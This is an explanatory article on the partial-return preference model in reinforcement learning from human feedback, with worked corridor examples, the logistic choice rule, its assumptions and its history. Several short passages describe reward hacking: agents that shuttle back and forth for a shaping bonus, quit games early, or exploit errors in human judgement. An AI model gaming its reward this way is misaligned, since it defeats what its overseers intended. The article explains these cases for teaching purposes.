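# The partial-return preference model in reinforcement learning from human feedback

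## Rewards, segments and learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a computer system using people's judgements of its behaviour. Usually, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. An algorithm then searches for a reward function, a numerical scoring rule that would explain those choices, and a second algorithm trains the system to score well under it. Engineers have used RLHF on simulated robots, video games and, most visibly, language models.

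Finding a scoring rule from people's choices requires a preference model, which gives the probability that a person picks the first stretch, given the person's hidden scores for both. The most common one, the partial-return model, adds up the reward inside each stretch and gives the stretch with the larger sum a higher probability of being chosen. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this model flawed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, partly because it ignores how good or bad a position each stretch starts from and ends in. Understanding their criticism requires a few terms from reinforcement learning.

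### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. Together, $s$, $a$ and $s'$ make up a transition. The next state can be random, but its probability depends only on the current state and action. This is the Markov property, and the whole set-up is called a Markov decision process after it. A reward function $r(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition. Training changes the policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

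The return is the total reward from a given step to the end of the episode. In many tasks, a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the further they are in the future.

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that discounting keeps the total reward finite when a task might never end and makes early rewards count more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and about 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent a slight incentive to reach it sooner. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and with $\gamma = 1$ there is no discounting.

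The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Subtracting the state value from the action value gives the action's advantage, written $A^\pi(s,a)$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates these quantities with chess, where $V$ is the value of a position to a player with a fixed way of playing, $Q$ is the value of making a particular move in that position, and the advantage is how much that move gains over the player's usual play.

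An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. A star marks values under such a policy, so the optimal advantage is

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

This number is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Its size is the expected return the agent loses by taking that action instead of a best one.

### A corridor

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Cell 0 is the goal, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. In every other cell, the agent can step toward the goal or away from it. Cell 10 has a wall behind it, so stepping away from the goal there leaves the agent in place. Every step earns a reward of −1, including a step into the wall. There is no discounting, and the environment is deterministic.

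Under the best policy, the agent moves straight to the goal. From cell 4, this takes four steps and gives a return of −4. In general, a state's value is minus its distance to the goal, $V^*(s) = -s$.

A step toward the goal from cell 4 earns −1 and lands in cell 3, which has value −3, so $Q^* = -4$ and the optimal advantage is 0. A step away earns −1 and lands in cell 5, which has value −5, so $Q^* = -6$ and the optimal advantage is −2, because the agent has wasted one step and needs another to undo it. At the wall, a step away leaves nothing to undo, so its optimal advantage is −1.

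| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ toward | $Q^*$ away | $A^*$ toward | $A^*$ away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | −6 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | −10 | −10 | −11 | 0 | −1 |

A cell's value can change a lot with the policy. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every cell needs 68 steps on average to get from cell 4 to the goal, so cell 4 has a value of −68 under that policy. Under the same policy, a step from cell 4 toward the goal has an advantage of +13. Ordinary advantages can therefore be positive, even though optimal advantages cannot.

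Other reward functions could describe the same task. Murphy works through a small grid world where the reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, every action has a value of 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. The values therefore don't indicate which way to go. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest path has the highest value. A reward of −1 per step favors the shortest path even without discounting.

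### Why learn a reward function

The reward for a corridor task is easy to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example, a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear which function would correspond to a clean table. The designer can use a simple approximation, but the agent may then maximize it without doing what anyone wanted.

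The corridor can show how that happens. Suppose a designer worries that the agent will take too long to stumble on the goal, and adds a bonus of 3 for every step toward it. Adding extra reward for intermediate progress is called reward shaping. A round trip between cells 4 and 3 now earns 2 for the step toward the goal and loses 1 for the step away, a net gain of 1. The agent can repeat the trip as often as it likes, so no policy that ends the episode can match one that shuttles back and forth for ever. Murphy describes the same problem in soccer, where an agent given a bonus for touching the ball may touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds the example of agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

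Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any fixed score for states, so that a step back cancels the bonus from the step forward. That policy is best under the original reward, so this form of shaping does not correct the original reward if it was wrong.

Another way to avoid the problem is to have a person demonstrate the task and infer a reward function from the demonstration, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires someone who can perform the task, and few people can control a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Yu, Wan and colleagues note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that several different reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour, so demonstrations generally don't determine the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner has difficulty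 outperforming its demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

Judging a behaviour is easier than performing it, but having a person reward every step is impractical because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore had people judge a small sample of behaviour, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and used a learned reward function for the rest. An agent trained this way may hack the reward by learning to exploit errors in human judgement. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this concern is still under debate.

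### Why two segments, and why no scores

A segment is a stretch of consecutive states and actions, $\sigma = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, which the person sees without any reward attached. In Christiano and colleagues' robot and game experiments, each segment was a video clip of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds, on average, to answer a question.

The clip length was a compromise. On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the team looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

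The team asked people which clip was better, rather than asking them to score each clip, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robotics tasks. This was a practical observation from running the experiments, and the team did not report it as a controlled measurement. They also ran a related test without human judges, in which a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip and the team fitted the reward function to those totals instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, where the team had clipped the rewards so that little more than their sign remained, neither approach was consistently better.

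Comparisons also have drawbacks. One answer carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which reward functions fitted to comparisons depended on irrelevant features of the behaviour. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) argues for ratings on the grounds that a comparison does not show how much better one segment is, or whether either is any good. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed people one clip at a time and asked them to rate it with labels such as "good" or "bad", in a set-up otherwise close to the 2017 one. The 2026 paper tested a newer rating method with people on two robotic tasks. It beat the older rating method, but participants varied a great deal in how they rated, which is the problem that had led the 2017 team to use comparisons.

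### The two stages

The procedure assumes that a person's choices are based on a reward function $r$, the true reward, which the algorithm never observes. The algorithm's estimate of it is the learned reward $\hat{r}$. In many experiments the true reward is known to exist. Researchers take a task that already has a reward function, hide that function from the agent, and have a program use it to answer the comparisons. They then measure the trained policy against the same function. When real people answer the comparisons, the existence of a true reward is a hypothesis.

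Stage one fits $\hat{r}$ to the comparisons. Each answer becomes a record $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)$, where $\mu = (1, 0)$ if the person chose the first segment, $(0, 1)$ if the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare two clips incomparable, and threw those pairs out. Write $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat{r})$ for the probability that a person whose reward function was $\hat{r}$ would choose $\sigma_1$. The fitting then follows the principle of maximum likelihood: among all candidate reward functions, pick the one that makes the observed answers most probable. For a set of clear choices that probability is a product with one factor per choice. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and the result is the cross-entropy loss:

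$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat{r}) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat{r})\Big]$$

If $\hat{r}$ gave the person's choice a probability of 0.9, that record adds about 0.11 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.1 it adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. A tie adds least when the predicted probability is one half. In practice $\hat{r}$ is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters in small steps to reduce the total loss.

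Stage two is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that $\hat{r}$ supplies the rewards instead of the environment. Any standard algorithm can improve the policy. With 700 human answers per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward on most of their simulated robotics tasks. In under an hour, they used 900 answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function.

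Training usually alternates between collecting comparisons, learning the reward and improving the policy, because a better policy visits states that the early clips never showed. In experiments that collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to very long rallies.

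In the first stage, $\hat{r}$ is judged by how well it predicts choices between short segments, but in the second, the agent uses it to plan whole episodes. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies. Even a reward function that predicts every answer in the data may lead the agent to choose the wrong actions.

### What the loss leaves open

The formula for the loss contains $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat{r})$, which has not yet been defined. Suppose a person compares two segments from the corridor that both start in cell 5. In the first, the agent walks to cell 4 and then cell 3. In the second, it walks to cell 6 and then cell 7. Knox and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair and suspect that most readers will prefer the segment made up of good moves. Even if the person does choose the first, and the candidate $\hat{r}$ is exactly right,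 with −1 for every step, we can't compute this comparison's contribution to the loss. $\hat{r}$ gives only four numbers, all −1, and no rule for turning them into a probability. Knox and colleagues call the loss "under-specified" until somebody chooses a preference model.

The choice of preference model affects the loss even in this small example. Under the partial-return model, both segments total −2, so the predicted probability of the person's answer is 0.5, as if they had tossed a coin, and the answer adds 0.69 to the loss. If the model also counted the value of the cell where each segment ends, the totals would be −5 and −9. With the same kind of noise in the person's choice, the predicted probability would rise to 0.98 and the loss would fall to 0.02.

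So even when the algorithm has already guessed a person's reward function correctly, the same answer from that person is pure noise under the first rule and strong confirmation under the second. The second rule leaves almost nothing to correct. Under the first, fitting can lower the loss only by moving $\hat{r}$ away from the truth, for instance by penalizing steps near the goal less than steps far from it, and stage two will then train a policy on that altered reward.

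## Partial return and the logistic choice rule

The partial-return model completes the loss in two steps. It first reduces each segment to a single number, the partial return, by adding up the rewards at the segment's $L$ transitions:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

It then turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \text{logistic}\big(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

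The logistic function rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $d = 0$. Swapping the two segments flips the sign of $d$, and $\text{logistic}(-d) = 1 - \text{logistic}(d)$, so the two choice probabilities add to 1. This leaves no probability for a tie, even though the loss function allows ties as labels.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature on learning from preferences has assumed this model, both for simulated robots and for language models.

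### From the Boltzmann form to the logistic

Christiano and colleagues wrote the rule as a ratio of exponentials. This is the Boltzmann distribution, which machine-learning researchers call the softmax, applied to two options. In its general form it has a temperature $T > 0$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)/T}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)/T} + e^{R(\sigma_2)/T}}$$

Dividing the top and the bottom by $e^{R(\sigma_1)/T}$ gives

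$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))/T}} = \text{logistic}\left(\frac{R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)}{T}\right)$$

and setting $T = 1$ gives the formula above. Knox and colleagues carry out the same algebra for an arbitrary score $f(\sigma)$ in place of the partial return. The logistic choice rule is therefore a separate decision from the decision to score segments by their sums, and a critic can reject either one and keep the other.

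Suppose the rewards in two segments sum to 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so at $T = 1$ the person picks the better segment with probability 0.88. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers this probability to 0.73, and at 10 it is 0.55, close to a coin toss. At 0.5 it is 0.98, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1. Many papers write $\beta$ for $1/T$, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes $\beta$ as a measure of human rationality.

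If the person picks the segment with the sum of 3, the answer adds $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$ to the loss, and if they pick the other one, it adds 2.13. If the two sums are equal, each segment has a probability of 0.50 of being picked.

Sums of 103 and 101 would give 0.88 as well, because the probability depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The comparison is clearest when the formula is solved for the difference:

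$$\log \frac{P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)}{P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)} = \frac{R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)}{T}$$

At $T = 1$, each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If segment A scores 2 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A scores 3 more than C, and the model predicts that a person will choose A over C with probability 0.95, even if nobody has compared them.

The same equation can be used to infer from people's choices how much better one segment is than another. If people choose A over B in 88 answers out of 100, the rewards in A must sum to about 2 more than those in B. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that this depends on the precise form of the noise in the choices. A person who never made mistakes would always choose a sum of 3 over a sum of 1, and would always choose 300 over 1 too, so the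 answers would show only which sum was larger.

### How one answer changes every step

Suppose the person chose $\sigma_1$, and let $p$ be the probability that the current learned reward gave to that choice. The loss for this answer is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the logistic function of the difference in learned sums. The derivative of $-\log \text{logistic}(d)$ is $-(1 - p)$. Each step's reward enters $d$ with a coefficient of $+1$ if the step belongs to the chosen segment and $-1$ if it belongs to the rejected one. Hence

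$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial\, \hat{r}_t} = \begin{cases} -(1-p) & \text{for each step of the chosen segment} \\ +(1-p) & \text{for each step of the rejected segment} \end{cases}$$

Training moves each step's reward slightly against the derivative of the loss. This raises the reward of every step in the chosen segment and lowers the reward of every step in the rejected segment, all by the same amount.

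The size of the move depends on how wrong the prediction was. With learned sums of 3 and 1, the factor $1 - p$ is 0.12 if the person chose the first segment and 0.88 if they chose the second, so the unexpected choice causes a move about seven times as large as the expected one. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) derives the same factor for language models that write out their reasoning before scoring a response, and calls it a "misalignment weight".

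An update changes the predicted rewards of a segment's steps by exactly equal amounts only if every transition has its own adjustable reward value, as in a table. The value of a transition that occurs twice in the chosen segment then changes twice as much, and the value of one that occurs equally often in both segments does not change. In a neural network, many transitions share parameters, so the predicted rewards of similar-looking steps change together and the changes are uneven. But the training signal is still the same for every step of a segment.

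The partial-return model amounts to a rule for credit assignment, the problem of deciding which moments of a behaviour led to the judgement of the whole. If a person prefers one clip of a robot because of a single clean landing, their choice doesn't identify the landing, so the update raises the estimated reward for the run-up and the wobble afterwards just as much. The landing stands out only after many comparisons, because it keeps appearing in chosen clips, while run-ups and wobbles appear about equally often in chosen and rejected clips and their updates roughly cancel.

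With too few comparisons, the cancelling is incomplete. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) stress that a loss of this kind constrains only the sum over a segment. A five-step segment has the same total whether its learned rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 or 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 or 9, −1, −1, −1, −1, so all three fit the person's answer equally well. But in the second stage the agent uses the rewards of individual steps, which differ across the three versions. Taranovic and colleagues found that learned scores were much more accurate for whole segments than for single steps, and they proposed a method that updates the policy using whole-segment scores. Their method adds up advantages instead of rewards, but the ambiguity is the same for any sum.

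Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, add a second term to the loss. They train a separate network to predict what happens next in the environment, and the added term pushes the learned reward to concentrate on the moments that network relies on most. On a set of robot-arm tasks, their method reached a success rate of at least 80% with as little as half the feedback that competing methods used. The tasks had hand-coded target rewards, so this is evidence that the default rule uses comparisons inefficiently, but not evidence about which moments people weigh most.

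### What the sum leaves out

Some changes to the rewards or to the behaviour have no effect on the predicted probabilities. The simplest is adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every transition, which raises both partial returns by $cL$ and leaves their difference unchanged. In the corridor, rewards of −1 and +1 per step therefore give identical predictions for any two walks of equal length, although an agent earning +1 per step would do best never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues noted that their comparisons did not determine this constant, and they shifted the learned rewards to have a mean of zero.

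The constant cancels because the segments are equally long. If one segment had three steps and the other had two, adding $c$ to the reward at each step would change the difference between their partial returns by $c$. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that unlimited comparisons between fragments of every length, including single transitions and an empty fragment, would determine the reward of every possible transition, including the constant. Knox and colleagues, like most others in the field, use pairs of equal length.

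The order of rewards within a clip also has no effect, because the model only uses their sum. If one clip earns all its reward in the first half second and another earns the same total in the last half second, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes the person is indifferent to when things happen within a clip.

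The formula also includes nothing from before or after the segment. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has received no penalty. In the other, the car starts out on course for a crash but ends up with only a scrape and a small penalty. The partial-return model predicts a preference for the clip that ends just before the crash. For a similar reason, it can predict a preference for a bad decision that happened to turn out well. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins within the segment, the formula includes the full winnings but not the odds against winning.

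Conversely, reward shaping changes the predictions but not the best policy. Without discounting, the bonus $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ adds up over a segment to $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start, because the intermediate terms cancel. In the corridor, setting $\Phi(s) = -s$ gives a bonus of +1 for a step toward the goal and −1 for a step away, so the rewards become 0 and −2. The best policy is still to walk to the goal, but the predicted probability that a person chooses a step toward the goal over a step away rises from 0.50 to 0.88.

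### Scale, length and discounting

Reward and temperature appear in the formula only as a ratio. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the probabilities as halving the temperature, so no amount of preference data can distinguish a person with strong preferences from one with weaker preferences who chooses less randomly. Knox and colleagues therefore fix $T = 1$, so the scale of the learned rewards reflects both the strength of the preferences and the randomness of the choices. If a person picks the better of two segments 73% of the time, the learned difference in partial return is 1. If they pick it 88% of the time, the difference is 2.

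Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so this ambiguity is mostly harmless. Knox and colleagues mention that the temperature is worth keeping when the loss contains terms besides the comparisons. Rescaling the reward may change those terms, while changing the temperature affects only the predicted choices.

At a fixed temperature, the model also implies that people become much more consistent as segments get longer. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.1 more reward per step than another. Over 10 steps the sums differ by 1, and the model predicts that people will choose the better behaviour with probability 0.73. Over 50 steps the sums differ by 5, and the probability rises to 0.99. Assmus and colleagues had to correct for this effect in experiments where a program compared whole episodes of a simulated robot. For several of the algorithms they tested,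 they multiplied the difference in total reward by an "expertise factor" of 10 divided by the number of steps, so that the same gap in average reward gave the same choice probability regardless of episode length.

A discount factor inside the segment would replace the plain sum with

$$R_\gamma(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $t$ counts from the start of the segment. Order would then matter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 3, 0, 0 sum to 3, while 0, 0, 3 sum to 2.43, and the model predicts the first with probability 0.64 instead of 0.50. A constant added to every step would still cancel, since both segments would gain the same discounted total.

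Christiano and colleagues considered discounting a reasonable alternative, but most later work has left it out. Knox and colleagues are wary of fixing $\gamma$ below 1, because research in psychology and economics has found that people don't generally discount by a constant factor per step. They also suspect that learning would go better if the algorithm discounted the way the person does, but nobody can observe how the person discounts. They present both points as speculation.

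### Five assumptions

The formula combines several claims that could fail independently of one another:

1. A fixed hidden reward lies behind the answers. It doesn't vary between the people who answer or drift while they work.
2. The reward for a step depends only on that step: the state, the action and the next state.
3. The person adds the steps up with equal weight.
4. Nothing outside the segment affects the choice.
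5. The noise is logistic and has the same temperature for every pair.

All five are open to doubt as descriptions of people. Lin and Brown tested what happens when the people who supply the comparisons want different things. They trained a single reward on comparisons in which most users favored one target and supplied ten times as much data as the rest. The learned reward scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, as all users preferred, but it gave too much reward to what the majority liked.

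Two papers from 2022 identify conditions that preferences must meet before a sum of rewards can represent them. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* adds an additivity axiom to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice between gambles. The added axiom implies that once part of a sequence is settled, a person can ignore that part when choosing the rest. A diner who wants variety violates it, because the best main course then depends on the starter. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* reaches discounted sums through a related condition: the agent must not care which of two histories gets delayed, even if it greatly prefers one of them. Whether people's preferences meet these conditions is an empirical question.

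Learning requires much less than the full list. The second stage needs a reward for every step, because standard reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of per-step rewards. A step can cover more than one observation. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues let the reward depend on the last four. But people don't have to judge clips by the same sum that the agent maximizes. A preference model could give some steps more weight than others, or let different people have different rewards, and still produce a per-step reward for the second stage.

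Ignoring everything outside the segment simplifies computation. To compute a partial return, the algorithm evaluates $\hat{r}$ once at each step of the segment, and the gradient follows directly. A model that also counted the value of the end state under the best policy would need that value under $\hat{r}$. The value changes whenever training adjusts $\hat{r}$, so in principle the algorithm would have to solve the whole task again after each adjustment. Knox and colleagues used an approximation and still found learning slower. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives this simplicity as one reason the partial-return model remains appealing, along with the amount of research already built on it.

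The logistic function is also used for convenience. Gradient-based training requires a probability that changes smoothly with the scores, and the logistic function provides one with an especially simple gradient. Assmus and colleagues mention that other functions could be used instead. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting it becomes ordinary logistic regression, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Using a single temperature for all pairs simplifies the model further, because the temperature can then be dropped from the formula.

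A good fit does not confirm that the learned numbers are rewards. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) write the same formula with an arbitrary function $g$ of each transition in place of the reward. Fitting finds whichever $g$ best predicts the choices. Interpreting that $g$ as a reward function assumes that people judged the segments by the reward inside them.

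### A tie in the corridor

The corridor example isolates the assumption that nothing outside the segment counts. All the other assumptions hold exactly if a person has a fixed reward of −1 for every step, adds the steps with equal weight and answers with logistic noise. Even then, the rewards for the two walks from cell 5, one toward the goal and one away from it, both sum to −2, so the model predicts each choice with probability 0.50.

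The tie remains if we change the temperature, the reward scale or the discount factor, or add a constant to the reward at every step. The difference between the sums is zero, so dividing it by any temperature leaves zero. Rescaling the rewards or adding a constant changes both sums equally, and with a discount factor of 0.9, both become −1.9. Reward shaping with $\Phi(s) = -s$ breaks the tie by changing the sums to 0 and −4, but the reward is then no longer the person's own −1 per step. Under the original reward, walking into the end wall twice from cell 10 also sums to −2, as does stepping back and forth between cells 4 and 5.

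The only exception among two-step segments is one that starts in cell 1 and reaches the goal in one step. If the missing second step counts as zero, that segment's partial return is −1, and the model predicts that it will be preferred over any other two-step segment with probability 0.73. Everywhere else in the corridor, the predictions are the same whether the agent moves toward the goal or away from it. The two walks from cell 5 end at different distances from the goal, three steps away in cell 3 and seven in cell 7, but the partial return includes neither distance.

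## How the model entered reward learning

The two steps of the partial-return model have separate histories. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, psychologists and statisticians worked out how to convert a difference in scores into a choice probability, mostly to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the quality of handwriting or the taste of pork. Adding up rewards over time comes from reinforcement learning. The combination became standard after 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents.

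### Measuring things that have no unit

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to place lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting samples and even political opinions on numerical scales, using only people's reports of which of two was heavier, darker or better. He started from the fact that people are inconsistent. The same observer may judge the same pair differently on different occasions, so he supposed that each sample produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever impression is stronger at the time. If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the distance between two typical values $S_1$ and $S_2$ can be worked out from how often the first sample wins:

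$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion of wins, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the two impressions, and $r$ is the correlation between them. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the spreads are equal and the correlation is zero. The distance is then $1.41\,x_{12}$, measured in units of the common spread. If an observer picks the first sample 76% of the time, $x_{12} = 0.71$ and the samples are one unit apart.

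Thurstone thought Case V was good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal spreads to be more useful, since some samples are more ambiguous than others. The partial-return model makes the same simplification as Case V when it uses one temperature for every pair of segments.

The logistic version came out of food testing. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that his interest began with tests of taste, smell and other sensory qualities, where people judge more easily and tire less if they try only a few samples at a time. In the model he published with Milton Terry in 1952, each item $i$ has a positive worth $\pi_i$, and

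$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

Writing each worth as $e^{R}$ turns this into the logistic choice rule, so a partial return corresponds to the logarithm of a worth.

Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The fitted worths of versions 1 to 4 are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. They imply that tasters should choose version 2 over version 1 in 83% of comparisons, and the tasters did so in 112 of 140, or 80%. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but the worths imply that 62% of tasters would choose version 3.

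Tasters had compared each of the other pairs at least 54 times, so Bradley could check the predicted proportions against the observed ones. He found no reason to doubt the model. In his experience it usually fitted food data well, and when it didn't, one of the items often had some characteristic the others lacked. Researchers can seldom check the model this way in reward learning, because people usually compare a given pair of clips only once.

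In the 1952 paper's own example, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. The first diet won only 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge, but 7 of 10 with the other. When the two judges' results are pooled, the diets look much alike, with 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20 comparisons each. Bradley attributes the differences in the data to disagreement between the judges. A reward function fitted to several people's pooled answers can hide disagreement in the same way.

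Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with first proposing the formula, for chess in 1929, and says that others rediscovered it later. He also reports that Thurstone's normal curve and the logistic curve give very similar results in practice. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews derivations of the formula and proves that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model of paired comparison by an explicit measure. Its simplicity is a good reason to try it first, but is not evidence about how people choose.

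R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the same formula from a condition on the choices themselves, without describing fluctuating impressions. Decision Science News traces this condition, the choice axiom, to his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, and the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation describes it as a core principle in psychology. The axiom holds that adding or removing other options does not change the odds of choosing one option over another. Each option then has a fixed weight, and people choose it with a probability proportional to that weight.

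Economists call the same rule multinomial logit. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that when all choices are between pairs, the classical condition for it is Luce's product rule, under which odds multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, the product rule implies that they choose A over C by 6 to 1.

Each of these models assigns one value to a whole item, such as the worth of a roast or the position of a handwriting sample on the scale. To apply them to behaviour that unfolds over time, researchers needed a rule for scoring a stretch of behaviour, and they didn't all choose the same one.

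### From whole trajectories to short clips

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published *Preference-based policy learning* in 2011, followed by two related papers in 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the later two. Akrour's team worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. They asked people to compare whole trajectories.

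The assumption that nothing outside the segment counts is harmless for whole trajectories, because no reward comes before or after them. If a person compared two complete walks from cell 5 to the goal in the corridor, the direct walk would have a sum of −5 and a walk with a detour would have a lower one, so the better walk would have the larger sum.

In 2012, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier, Weiwei Cheng and Sang-Hyeun Park published a paper that Christiano and colleagues place in a line of work on the general problem of reinforcement learning from preferences rather than numerical rewards.

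Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli came closer to the later method of asking for comparisons, but used a different scoring rule. According to Christiano and colleagues, Wilson's group assumed that the reward was the distance to an unknown "target" policy, which was a linear function of hand-coded features. Under this rule, a person prefers the segment closer to what the target policy would have done. In the corridor, if the target policy walks straight to the goal, the walk from cell 5 to cell 3 matches it at both steps and the walk to cell 7 matches it at neither. The rule therefore predicts a clear preference for the walk to cell 3, whereas the partial-return model predicts a tie.

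Wilson's team also assumed that they could reset the system to any state, so the two segments in a pair could start from the same state. They never tested their response model on people. They generated the answers in their experiments with the same Bayesian model that they used for learning.

In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons of trajectories, with a reward that was linear in features of the trajectory, and had the algorithm actively choose which questions to ask. A linear reward connects easily to the partial return. If each feature of a trajectory is a total over its steps, such as total distance travelled, then

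$$w \cdot \Phi(\sigma) = w \cdot \sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t) = \sum_t w \cdot \phi(s_t, a_t)$$

and the score is a sum of per-step rewards. A feature such as the closest approach to another car is a minimum, not a total, and a score that includes it can't be split up this way.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features with neural networks and the whole trajectories with clips. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's team had, but used less than ten times as much human time.

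| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Human answers per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Agent's discount factor | 0.995 | 0.99 |

The agent discounted the learned rewards, although the model of the person did not. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent starting at the beginning of a 25-step clip gives the last step about 21% less weight than the first.

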